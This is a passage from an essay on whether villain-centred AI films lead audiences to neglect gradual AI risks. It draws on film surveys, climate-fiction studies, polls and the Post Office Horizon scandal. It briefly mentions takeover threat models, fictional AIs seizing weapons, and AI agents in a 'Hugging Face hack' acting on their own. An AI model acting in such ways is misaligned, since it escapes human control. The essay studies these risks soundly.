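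Five seasons also gave the writers far more chances to earn points than a two-hour film has, though Noessel notes that they had more chances to make mistakes too. He was not looking for stories without villains, and *Alien* came second, *2001* fourth and *The Terminator* eighth. These films did well because researchers also worry about machines that nobody can switch off and that place no value on human life.

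### The Entity and other recent AIs

Noessel's survey stops in 2018. In 2023, Empire magazine remarked that all-seeing, malicious AIs had become hard to avoid in blockbusters. Its examples included the Entity, the enemy in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025). The Entity is a program that has spread through the world's networks and, in the second film, takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. Governments add to the danger because each would rather own the Entity than destroy it, which is the kind of structural problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. But the Entity still has a plan, and the danger passes when Tom Cruise's character helps trap it.

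Stat Significant complained that the characters in *The Final Reckoning* spend scene after scene explaining the Entity's plan, and that the Entity has none of the charisma of a great human villain. The film-makers left out the body and face that make a villain fun to watch, but kept the single hostile mind.

A director can also start with a diffuse problem and end up with a villain. According to the NZ Herald, Chris Weitz's inspiration for *AfrAId* (2024) was "surveillance capitalism", the idea that technology companies exploit people's data and undermine their humanity. He did not initially intend to make a film about an evil AI, but a malicious AI became his focus after ChatGPT and similar programs amazed the public. This is only one film, but critics of villain stories complain about exactly this substitution.

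Other recent films put the blame elsewhere. In *Companion* (2025), a man controls the mood and intelligence of his robot girlfriend, and an article by the payments company Mastercard points out that the technology works exactly as designed. *Mercy* (2026) deals with automated justice, with an AI judge giving a detective 90 minutes to show that he didn't murder his wife. Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) is about preventing an AI apocalypse, but *Mind the Glitch*, an article about its trailer, describes the AI as a "nonsense engine" instead of a mastermind.

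Human villains are common too. In November, Chow wrote in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (2026) about a "slew of movies about tech villains" that could harm the industry's AI ambitions. A count of AI characters would miss any of these films that have no AI characters.

### What friend or foe leaves out

A sample of films with an AI character leaves out most stories about forms, formulas and procedures. Among the films that remain, labeling an AI "friend" or "foe" records whether it is hostile, but not how much of the harm it causes or what else goes wrong. If half of screen AIs are villains, anywhere from none to all of the films they appear in could also depict a diffuse failure.

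Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) has a lovable robot and a hostile autopilot, so a researcher classifying films could label its AI friend, foe or both. None of these labels covers the ship's passengers, who have passed all their thinking on to computers, according to ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026). They can barely walk, which nobody planned. In *WarGames* (1983), some missile crews fail to launch during a drill, so officials hand the job to a computer. The computer is neither friend nor foe, but it nearly starts a nuclear war because it can't distinguish a game from a real attack.

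*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises a Japanese team's study that sorted fictional AIs into four types. Human-like AI was the most common type. The "machine" type has little consciousness, generally doesn't learn, and often does damage because it can't adapt. The factories in *Autofac* fit this type well. The other two types help individual people or run infrastructure.

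*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examines nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. Rebellious AIs tended to be independent, general-purpose minds in very violent films, while AIs that cared for people or managed things tended to appear in stories of coexistence. Nine films are too few to establish a pattern, but if this pattern holds more widely, audiences mostly see administrative AI portrayed as reassuring, even though gradual disempowerment would probably begin with that kind of AI.

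*AI movies and dystopian/utopian futures* (2020science, 2026) sorts 169 films from 1927 to 2026 into eight categories by the kind of future they imagine. Andrew Maynard, who writes about science fiction films and technology and posts as 2020science, says he couldn't find a good database of films in which AI helps bring about a dystopia or utopia. His categories suit the dispute better than "friend" and "foe" because a dystopia doesn't need a villain. But he included only films in which AI drives the plot, and a single machine can still cause a dystopia.

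### A better count

To test the charge, a count would need to record at least whether anyone intends the main harm in each film, how many people or systems contribute to it, how fast it happens, and the answer to the replacement question. Four films show how these can differ.

| Film | Does anyone intend the harm? | Who contributes? | How fast? | Would removing or replacing one agent largely stop it? |
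|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Yes, HAL | HAL, and the officials who had it keep a secret | Hours | Yes |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Yes, the Entity | The Entity, and governments that want to own it | Days | Yes |
| *WarGames* | No | A teenage hacker, a computer, and the officials who automated the launch | Days | Only if the new computer could tell a game from a war |
| *WALL-E* (the passengers' helplessness) | No | Everyone on the ship, and the company that built it | Centuries | No |

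The coder should also record who made the AI. A University of Cambridge study of influential AI films found that a third of the AI scientists (37 characters) were portrayed as geniuses. A film can therefore present the development of AI as one person's achievement or fault, even if the AI isn't a villain.

At least two people should code each film independently. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement they close. For example, if they agree on 80% of films and guessing would have produced 50% agreement, kappa is 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). If they often disagreed about the replacement question, it would be too vague to use in a count.

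The sample has to be large, because diffuse failure may be rare. If it is the main harm in 5% of AI films, a random sample of 120 would include about six such films, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an AI film. According to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020, several times as many as Noessel, Maynard, or Peiro and colleagues used.

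A language model could answer the four questions for thousands of films, with people checking a sample of its answers. It should work from scripts where possible, because plot summaries focus on what the characters do to each other. A short summary of *Alien* might well omit the contract that forces the crew to land. The results also need weighting by audience size. If five villain films sell 30 million tickets each and five films without villains sell 10 million each, the villain films are half of the total but account for three quarters of the tickets.

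Nearly all of these counts cover only the screen. Noessel's list includes *Autofac* because it has a television adaptation, but leaves out "The Machine Stops", "Computers Don't Argue" and Watts's novels. Prose writers may well produce more stories about AI failures with no villain, since they can follow a file from office to office without having to make it look exciting. Sermanet and colleagues did include novels, but they asked their language model for works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision. That would tend to leave out stories in which the harm happens because nobody, human or machine, really decides anything.

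## What climate fiction shows about telling a catastrophe without a culprit

Climate change comes from the actions of billions of people, most of whom mean no harm, and it hurts people gradually. Novelists and film-makers have told stories about it for decades, and researchers have measured how some of those stories affect audiences. That makes climate fiction the best-studied test of whether a story about gradual harm can hold people's attention without a villain.

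### Disasters that star nobody

In a 1991 memo, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, suggested that the bank encourage dirty industries to move to the poorest countries. (He later said the memo was ironic.) The literary scholar Rob Nixon opens *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) with this memo. Nixon writes that if Summers had proposed invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction, everyone would have recognised the plan as violent.

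Nixon uses the term "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, so people usually don't think of it as violence. One result is that its victims are undercounted. In 2003 a New York Times editorial said that the United States had killed, or helped to kill, at least 1.5 million people in Vietnam "during our dozen years there". That time frame leaves out everyone who died after the war from Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed on the country. Its poisons still build up in the ducks and fish that people eat.

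Writers find it hard to make gripping stories out of disasters that, as Nixon puts it, "are anonymous and that star nobody". A slow build-up of toxins can't hold people's attention the way burning towers do, and slow violence rarely ends in a clear victory or defeat. Politicians have a similar problem, because the benefits of acting arrive long after the next election. Nixon supports this with examples rather than measurements of audiences. He thinks writers can overcome the difficulty, and much of his book is about those who did.

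Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned the American public against the pesticide DDT. It opens with a fable about a town where the birds have vanished and children fall ill and die within hours. Carson rules out witchcraft and enemy action, and writes, "The people had done it themselves." The town is imaginary, but Carson says that each of its misfortunes had really happened somewhere. By putting them in one place, she made a scattered harm visible without inventing a culprit.

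Slow violence can still have culprits, because Nixon's term describes how long a harm takes, whether or not anyone intends it. Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years. Climate change is only partly a diffuse failure, so a climate story can blame an oil company without avoiding the truth.

### Too big to see

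The philosopher Timothy Morton's *Hyperobjects* (2013) defines a hyperobject as something spread so widely across time and space, compared with a human being, that nobody can ever see the whole of it. Morton's examples include global warming and all the plutonium in the world, half of which will still be here in 24,000 years. People can't feel the climate itself, only local weather such as rain.

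A novelist who describes a heatwave shows only one small part of climate change, and it may not be clear whether warming caused that heatwave. Suppose warming has made a certain kind of heatwave five times as likely. Four out of five such heatwaves would not have happened without warming, but nobody can say which four. A story about people gradually handing decisions over to AI has the same problem, because they don't lose control in any single decision.

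The concept of a hyperobject is so broad that it probably covers the English language and the world economy as well as climate change. It explains why writers find climate change difficult, but it doesn't help them much in deciding what to put in the next scene.

### Too strange for a novel

In March 1978 the novelist Amitav Ghosh, then a student in Delhi, took a road he rarely used, and a tornado passed directly over him. It killed at least 30 people and was the first tornado on record in the region. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), Ghosh says he kept the newspaper cuttings and repeatedly tried to use them in a novel, but failed each time. He suspects he would not have believed such a scene in anyone else's book.

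Ghosh's explanation is that the realist novel developed alongside the mathematics of probability. Older works such as *The Arabian Nights* move from one marvel to the next. Realist novels also depend on unusual events, but their authors hide these among the details of ordinary life. A novelist who includes freak weather risks having critics treat the book as fantasy or science fiction. Because climate change makes such weather more common, Ghosh argues, serious novelists have largely avoided writing about climate change.

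Ghosh's complaint is nearly the reverse of Nixon's. Nixon worries that slow violence is too undramatic to hold people's attention, while Ghosh thinks climate change is too dramatic for the realist novel, which suits slow, regular change. If Ghosh is right, the realist novel should suit institutional drift, in which nothing improbable has to happen. But he also argues that such novels rarely extend beyond a person, a family or a nation, which would make it hard to show many institutions drifting together.

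Improbable events also become likely if a novel covers enough time. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, it has about an even chance of flooding at least once in 70 years (1 − 0.99^70). If warming raises the yearly chance to 5%, the 70-year chance rises to 97%. A family saga set on that river would be less realistic without a flood. Ghosh had already included a similar disaster in *The Hungry Tide* (2004), in which a storm surge kills one of the main characters, though he found the scene extraordinarily hard to write.

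### The novels Ghosh passes over

The literary scholar Ursula Heise, in *Climate Stories*, objects that science fiction writers have long done what Ghosh wants. George Turner described class divisions in a flooding Melbourne in *The Sea and Summer* (1987), and Kim Stanley Robinson has written a series of climate novels. Ghosh sets science fiction aside because he thinks it is about other worlds, whereas climate change is happening in this one. Heise calls this an oddly literal misunderstanding, since stories about the future are usually about the present. She asks why it should matter whether mainstream novelists cover the subject if other writers already do.

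Ghosh acknowledges the exceptions. In a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis' *Amitav Ghosh asks, “Where Is the Fiction About Climate Change?”*, he names seven literary novelists who have written about environmental change, including Barbara Kingsolver and Ian McEwan, but says that even a list of 100 would not change his view of the mainstream. That makes his claim hard to refute, and Sadia Abbas complains that its target keeps shifting, from art in general to literary fiction and then to the people who decide what counts as literary fiction.

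The opposite position is no easier to test. In *The Anthropocene Unconscious*, Mark Bould asks what would happen if readers stopped assuming that a story is not about the environmental crisis, and he finds traces of the crisis across film, television and literature. But if nearly every story is about climate change, we probably can't learn much by counting them.

Vandana Singh, a physicist who writes science fiction, published a more practical response in *Strange Horizons*. She disagrees with Ghosh about the genre but admits that climate change is a niche interest even there, and that a convention she had attended near Boston had no panels on it. Her account of a library book club shows that readers of a popular novel about a slow disaster may not notice what caused it. The club discussed Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012), a realist novel about monarch butterflies that turn up in Tennessee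 because the climate has changed. The members loved the book but had no idea how serious the crisis was or that social and economic forces had created it.

Ghosh's complaint is also out of date. In November 2025, Rashmee Roshan Lall's *When climate fiction stops being fiction* described bookshelves "increasingly loaded" with books on the subject, including a new novel by McEwan.

### Storms, committees and a comet

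Roland Emmerich's film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) makes climate change sudden and immediate, two of the qualities Gilbert thought people respond to in a threat. An Atlantic current shuts down, and within days enormous storms freeze much of the northern hemisphere. A climate scientist sets out through the snow to rescue his son, who is sheltering in a New York library. In one scene, frost chases the characters along a corridor as a monster would.

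The vice president in Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* ignores the scientist's warnings, but he isn't really a villain, and by the end he admits on television that he was wrong. A better vice president might have evacuated people sooner but could not have stopped the storm. The film earned more than $500 million, which is good evidence that a disaster story can attract a large audience without a culprit.

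Scientists worry that the current could weaken or collapse over decades, but no storm could freeze a continent in a few days. The speed also leaves Emmerich's characters no time to argue about power stations or taxes. Viewers see people survive climate change until the storm ends and the sky clears, but never see them decide what to do about it.

Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) keeps the slowness and gives up much of the suspense. It has 106 short chapters, some in the form of meeting notes or eyewitness accounts, and the narrators include refugees, a photon and a carbon atom. The characters pump water from under glaciers to slow their slide, and persuade central banks to create a currency that rewards people for keeping carbon out of the air. Together the measures start to bring carbon dioxide down, though no single one saves the world.

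This structure suits a problem with many causes. One chapter explains that about 500 people run the organisations that own most of the world's fossil fuel, and that most of them are decent people doing their jobs. Replacing a few of them would change little. But readers barely get to know most of the narrators, and some chapters are close to lectures. Robinson evidently knew the risk, because he opens with a heatwave in India that kills about 20 million people and describes it through one aid worker who survives. Some of his characters also want somebody to punish, and terrorists bring down passenger planes to stop people flying.

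Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021) replaces climate change with a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months. Two astronomers can't get the president or the hosts of a television show to take it seriously. The government finally launches a mission to deflect the comet, then calls it back because Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire, wants to break the comet up and mine it. His plan fails, and nearly everyone dies.

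Netflix subscribers watched *Don't Look Up* for 152 million hours in one week, a record at the time. The allegory works well for the way people ignore scientists. McKay is funny about how politicians and broadcasters avoid bad news, and viewers can easily recognise the incentives involved. But the comet is a poor stand-in for climate change, because nobody caused it, nobody has to change how they live to prevent the collision, and one successful mission would have been enough. The answer to the replacement question is probably yes, because the first mission would have continued without Isherwell.

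### What audiences took away

Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. In his 2004 report, 83% of those who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Some of that gap may have existed already, because the viewers had chosen to go. About one adult in ten saw the film in a cinema, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised the national figure by only about one percentage point. Leiserowitz found no shift in the country as a whole.

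Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British audiences before and after the same film. Afterward, viewers were more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the fiction, which is a serious drawback of speeding up a disaster in a story.

The fullest account for novels is Matthew Schneider-Mayerson's *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018). He used an online marketplace for small paid jobs to recruit 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 climate novels and similar works. He required them to describe the plot in their own words and removed anyone who had copied a description from the internet. He also asked 205 randomly chosen users of the same website about their backgrounds and opinions.

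| | Readers of climate fiction | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Concerned about climate change a great deal or a fair amount | 72.3% | 57.4% |

The readers may have been more concerned to begin with, since the books' covers usually announce the subject. But several had clearly noticed gradual harm. One man said of Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* that a future "doesn't have to be an apocalyptic future to be terrifying", and that it could be a slow loss of food, water and other basic needs. Another, who described himself as very conservative, didn't find a novel about a new ice age very exciting, but it made him think about how small changes in the oceans add up. He understood that the harm accumulates, but he put the warming at a degree a year, which is dozens of times too fast.

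These readers had presumably finished the books, so their answers can't show how many others gave up partway through. Many also reported intensely negative feelings, which Schneider-Mayerson thought might discourage people from acting.

An experiment can separate the effect of a story from the effect of who chooses to read it. For *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson, Abel Gustafson and colleagues assigned people to read one of two short stories about climate change or a story on an unrelated subject. The participants were concerned or cautious about global warming; people who were already alarmed or who dismissed it were left out.

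Neither climate story has a villain who causes the warming. In Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", the government pays a man in the drought-stricken American West to remove thirsty trees from a riverbank. He secretly plants more of them so that the work won't run out, which is an example of specification gaming by a human. In Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a businessman enjoys his upgrade to first class while an elderly scientist tells him how bad the climate will get and a passenger dies across the aisle.

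Both stories made readers more worried and more likely to expect disasters and poverty from global warming. The two had similar effects, although one is set in a ruined future and the other on an ordinary flight, according to Schneider-Mayerson's description of his research in Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* The researchers called the effects small, a word psychologists often use for a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, about 58% of people who read a climate story would be more worried than the average reader of the unrelated one, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

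A month later the researchers could no longer detect any effect. A smaller effect may have remained, since detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* adds that novels may have longer-lasting effects than short stories, and that people usually need to hear a message repeatedly before it sticks. It also reports that much of the effect came from readers feeling absorbed in the story, and sometimes from identifying with a character. This fits the idea that audiences need someone to follow, but it doesn't show whether they also need someone to blame, because the researchers didn't test a version with a villain.

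Newer experiments give little reason to expect more. Researchers gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter in the voice of someone from the future, or a similar letter in the voice of their own future child. Both letters increased the parents' concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policies or how much they gave to an environmental charity.

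Fiction might still reach people who avoid frightening news, though it doesn't seem to attract them especially. *Approaching Climate Change Through Fiction?* (2025) describes two experiments, with 157 and 506 participants, on whether people prefer fiction or non-fiction about climate change. Those who don't usually avoid threats preferred non-fiction, while those who do had no preference.

### How often films mention it

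The Climate Reality Check, modelled on the Bechdel test for women in films, is a test of whether climate change exists in a film's world and whether a character knows about it. Good Energy, a nonprofit that advises screenwriters, and Schneider-Mayerson's research group at Colby College applied it to 250 of the most popular films released from 2013 to 2022. Climate change existed in 32 of them (12.8%), and a character knew about it in 24 (9.6%).

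The test is easy to pass. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) passed in a later round. In it, an intelligence chief predicts a war over the last drinkable water and breathable air, but the rest of the film is about stopping the Entity, a malicious AI. The film would count as both a villain film and a climate film, so a film can include a slow danger and still give the audience a hostile machine.

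### Where AI differs

Like climate change, slow AI failures cause harm that is spread out, often arrives late, and comes from choices that made sense to the people who made them. So stories about these failures can probably hold an audience without a villain, and one short story will probably change opinions only slightly and briefly.

But climate change has a physical cause that scientists can measure. An observatory in Hawaii has recorded the carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, when the level was about 315 parts per million. It is now above 420, and a novelist can have a character read out the number. No instrument measures how much influence humans have lost to machines, so a writer has to persuade readers that the loss is real as well as make them care about it. The people in the 2020 experiment already took global warming at least somewhat seriously. A story about gradual disempowerment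 might teach its readers more, because the idea would be new to most of them, or they might dismiss it as invented.

Unlike carbon dioxide, AI systems can also act as agents. When Robinson lets a carbon atom narrate a chapter, readers don't think carbon has intentions, but the AI agents in the Hugging Face hack did act on their own. McKay had to replace climate change with a comet to get a culprit like Isherwell, while someone writing about AI can make the AI itself the culprit. That makes an AI story easier to plot, but it also makes it harder to keep the audience interested in the many ordinary decisions that gave the AI its power.

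## Whether audiences overlook gradual AI risks

One short story may have little effect, but people have been watching films about hostile machines for most of their lives, and some specialists think this has influenced them. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they complained that popular stories about superintelligence may distract the public from more pressing problems.

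In polls from the autumn of 2026, people worried more about slow harms such as job loss, dependence on machines and the loss of reliable information than about an AI takeover. If villain-centered fiction made audiences overlook gradual risks, the results should be roughly the reverse.

### What Americans fear

In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be badly wrong. All five found more people negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

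One of the five polls, conducted in October among 2,545 adults, also covered specific dangers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the share of respondents who saw a high risk of each.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
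| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI as saw a high risk of extinction. The first risk is the closest match to accumulated delegation, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all rated it high. But most people probably take "high risk" to mean "likely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might not call that high and could still worry about it more than about inequality.

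AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. "Human control" could mean stopping a Skynet or stopping officials from handing one decision after another to AI, so the result doesn't settle whether audiences overlook gradual risks.

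The same person can have both fears. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, says his main worry is job loss, including his own, and he pictures self-driving trucks driving the highway day and night. He also brings up *The Terminator*, because "people relate to that".

Quinnipiac asked in its September poll, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That 73% total is more than double the share who in October saw a high risk of extinction. The wording probably explains most of the gap, because it is easy to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen.

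*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is evidence against the view that films have taught people to fear only the machine. But both answers involve someone or something that does the harm. The pollsters left out diffuse failure, so a person who worried most about harm that nobody intends had no answer to choose.

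Other surveys confirm that people worry about slower harms. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that majorities are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and online disinformation.

All of these polls have the same weakness as a test of whether people overlook gradual AI risks. Pollsters read out a list of dangers, which can prompt people to consider ones they hadn't thought of. It would be better to ask people what worries them about AI and let them answer in their own words. None of the lists included many systems failing at once or institutions drifting from their purpose. People who fear for their jobs are usually thinking of their wages, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about what comes afterwards,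 when employers and governments no longer need people and can ignore them. The polls don't show how many people have considered that later danger.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals and conservatives have presumably seen much the same films, so films are unlikely to explain why only liberals became more concerned. News and party politics are more plausible explanations.

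### Likely harms and terrible ones

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI experts and 396 registered American voters. The survey covered 18 scenarios, ranging from monopolies and the loss of privacy to extinction. Respondents judged both how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two and how much it would affect society, whereas most polls include only one question about each danger.

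Voters gave the risks higher ratings than experts did overall, for likelihood and especially for impact, and were particularly worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. They also rated the existential scenarios, such as an AI takeover, as more likely than experts did, as one might expect if films had exaggerated the risk. But both groups thought these scenarios much less likely than slower economic or ethical harms, though much worse if they happened.

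The study's categories don't separate sudden harms from gradual ones very well. In its example of the collapse of civilisation, people gradually lose control of an automated food supply until there is mass famine, which could happen without a hostile machine. In another scenario, AI takes over the world's governments. Both count as existential, and people who thought one would be very damaging tended to think the same of the other, with a correlation of 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters.

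Voters who thought misuse or geopolitical trouble likely also tended to think a catastrophe likely, whereas experts treated these dangers as more independent of each other. This may be because some people worry about everything and rate every risk as likely. That is a simpler explanation than a popular version of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which ordinary harms build up to a collapse.

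Neither sample was ideal. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and 1.5% agreed to take part, perhaps because those who did were unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI. The voters came from a website for paid surveys, though the researchers weighted their answers to match the electorate.

### Headlines about extinction

To find out whether one fear displaces another, researchers have to frighten some people and not others, because a survey can't show this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that did so with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

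1. They took real headlines and opening paragraphs about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how well it was written.
2. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.
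3. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. In the last experiment, which had 4,800 participants, everyone rated all three.

Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance. This rating should have fallen if attention to one danger came at the expense of another. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

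One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

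This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of fear to divide among AI risks. It supports the title of a blog post about the experiments, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. But it may not extend to villain stories, because the participants read news, not fiction. Readers of a headline about extinction learn explicitly that experts are worried, while viewers of a film about a violent machine have to decide for themselves what it has to do with real AI.

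The control group is also a problem because most of its members, though they had read no headlines, had surely seen films about killer robots. If decades of these films had already distracted them from immediate harms, five more alarming items might make no difference, and the experiment would miss the effect. However, the control group was already more worried about immediate harms, which is hard to explain if films had distracted them.

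The immediate harms in the experiments, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, are regularly in the news. A gradual loss of human influence is less familiar, so it may be easier to push aside. Participants also didn't have to divide limited money or time, whereas an official who worries about two dangers may have the staff to work on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

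### After the film

Researchers have rarely tested how films about AI affect their viewers. For a master's thesis, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, Dorfling (2020) surveyed viewers of two such films. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer turns household robots against people for their own protection. *Chappie* (2015) is about a police robot that becomes conscious. Both films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterwards, but the effect was short-lived, as in the climate experiments.

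The thesis also found that the films had little influence on what people feared or expected from AI. Viewers used them to illustrate ideas they had picked up elsewhere. Theusch's remark about *The Terminator* fits this finding, since the film gives him a picture of losing control, while his main fear comes from his job. But the thesis tested only two films, and both have likeable robot heroes, which Dorfling thinks kept the films from being very optimistic or very pessimistic. A film whose only likeable characters are human might leave a stronger impression.

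Watching many films over a lifetime may influence people's attitudes in ways that a single film can't. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found more opposition among people who had seen more films about frightening armed AIs. The films may have caused the opposition, or people who already disliked the idea of armed robots may have remembered more of the films.

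Newer experiments address the dispute more directly but do not settle it. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms people named with and without the help of stories. In the control group, three kinds of harm (worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. People who had read a story gave more varied answers, and those who had also discussed one gave the most varied. Entropy, a measure of variety that rises as answers spread more evenly over more categories, was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for the discussion group. These scores are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm. Only people in the discussion group mentioned political or cultural harms.

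Wei Dai had worried that readers of a vivid story would think its danger was the only one. In this experiment, stories broadened the range of dangers people could think of, but the experiment did not measure how much people cared about them.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. This gives critics of villain stories only limited support, because the study tested campaign messages rather than fiction, and messages about unemployment and extinction differ in much more than whether they have a villain.

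Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives one group a takeover story, another an equally gripping story about gradual loss of control, and a third an unrelated story, then measures concern about both dangers immediately and again some weeks later. Until someone does, the best evidence of how a drama can affect attention to a neglected failure comes from a case involving an accounting system.

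### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from ICL, a British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters run local branches as small businesses, and the Post Office held them liable when money was missing. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Many sub-postmasters paid the difference out of their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

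| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | The magazine Computer Weekly reports the cases of seven sub-postmasters. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helps to found a campaign group later that year. |
| July 2013 | Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office report that bugs have affected 76 branches. The Post Office ends their work in 2015. |
| December 2019 | Bates and 554 others settle a lawsuit for £57.75 million, most of which goes on legal costs. A judge finds that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". |
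| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions. |
| 1–4 January 2024 | ITV broadcasts *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama in four parts. |
| 10 January 2024 | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promises a law to clear the victims. |
| 24 May 2024 | The law takes effect and quashes hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passes its own soon afterwards. |

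More than nine million people watched the first episode within about a week, and ITV later put the audience at over 13 million. Dozens of former sub-postmasters contacted lawyers for the first time. More than a million people signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, of an honour she had received from the Queen, and she gave it up.

When ITV showed the drama, a public inquiry was already under way, and the government had offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction the courts had overturned. In December 2023, its own advisers on compensation had recommended clearing everyone. But courts had quashed only 93 convictions, about a tenth of the total, because each victim had to appeal separately. Parliament almost never overturns court verdicts, and it is hard to believe that ministers would have proposed doing so within a week of the broadcast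 without so many angry viewers.

Redress has been slower than the law. By the middle of 2025, the government had paid about £1.1 billion to more than 7,000 people, including many who were never prosecuted but had lost money or their businesses. In its first report, that July, the inquiry said at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Bates reached his own settlement in November 2025, 22 years after the Post Office ended his contract. Police were still investigating and expected any trials to be years away.

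### Victims, executives and a helpline

Gwyneth Hughes, who wrote the drama, had to make a software fault interesting, and did so without giving the software a personality. Horizon appears mainly as numbers on a screen. In an early scene, Jo Hamilton, who runs a village shop and post office in Hampshire, phones the helpline about a shortfall, follows its instructions, and watches the sum she owes double. Viewers can see that she is honest and that nobody believes her, even if they don't understand the bug.

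The helpline also told callers that nobody else had the problem. Forster's menders likewise refuse to tell Vashti who else has complained. A correlated failure looks like bad luck or dishonesty to anyone who can see only one case. In Hughes's series, sub-postmasters from around the country meet in a village hall and realise how many others had the same problem.

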